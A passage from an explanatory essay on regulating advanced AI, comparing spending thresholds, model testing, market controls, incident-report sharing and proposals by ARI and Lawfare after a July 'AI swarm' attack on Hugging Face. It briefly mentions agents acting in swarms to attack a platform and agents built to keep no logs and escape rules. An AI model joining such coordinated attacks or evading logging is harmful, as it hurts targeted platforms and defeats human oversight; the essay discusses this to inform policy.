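Regulating large companies is also somewhat useful whatever form AGI takes, as long as those companies keep supplying the most capable models. But spending is a crude measure of danger. The law would cover a company that spent $1 billion on harmless general assistants and miss a small firm whose new system for coordinating models made ten ordinary ones dangerous. Delegating the definitions to an agency can still work if the form changes, provided the agency's powers are wide enough, but businesses then have to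 plan around definitions that may change every year.

Testing models works best when the danger lies inside a single model, while controls on markets and protocols work best when it comes from exchanges between many. A legislature that doesn't know which to expect could adopt both, applying each only above a certain size so that most businesses avoid the combined cost. Small agents that interact privately would still escape both sets of rules.

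Sharing information about accidents depends less on the form AGI takes than the other strategies do. Meyers and colleagues think it is reasonable to make one company mainly responsible before a product's release, because that avoids duplicate checks. After release, they would require everyone involved to share what the others need to deal with an incident. The AI Act does not fully require this. If ten models below the systemic-risk threshold caused an accident together, their providers and the companies using them would have no duty under the Act to tell one another about it. A duty to share such reports would not require anyone to decide whether the ten models were one AI. However, investigators would still have to analyze the reports, and companies would want protection for their trade secrets.

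### Proposals after the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face prompted calls for stricter rules in several countries. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) quotes the Canadian technology analyst Carmi Levy, who thought the consequences so far were "fairly benign" but expected much worse if people with bad intentions used such agents. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the models' abilities were new, although the concern was not. In the United States, Senator Warner cited the attack to support his bill on agents.

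Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants enforceable federal rules for frontier developers. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI objects that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks involved. It claims that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, written after three states had passed frontier laws, ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models based on criteria it has not specified. If so, the government is holding developers to a standard they cannot plan to meet because they haven't seen it.

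Another American proposal, described in the law and national security publication Lawfare, would delegate much of the work to the industry. All frontier developers would have to follow legally binding rules set by a self-regulatory organisation like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Developers could appeal to the government agency supervising the organisation, and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would stifle innovation, but according to Lawfare, careful design could limit both dangers. Lawfare also reports that the executive branch is actively considering the idea.

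Some official guidance deals with groups of agents, including the European Commission's draft on linked systems and the Australian report on multi-agent systems, but neither is a binding standard. Technical standards could be more useful than a new statute here, because engineers can revise them faster and apply them to agents from different companies. But someone could still ignore the standards and build agents that keep no logs.

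ARI's federal rules and the self-regulatory organisation would both apply to frontier developers. That scope fits the July attack, in which one large company had trained and was running almost all the agents. It would fit much less well if the next swarm came from 200 small firms, none of which counted as a frontier developer.
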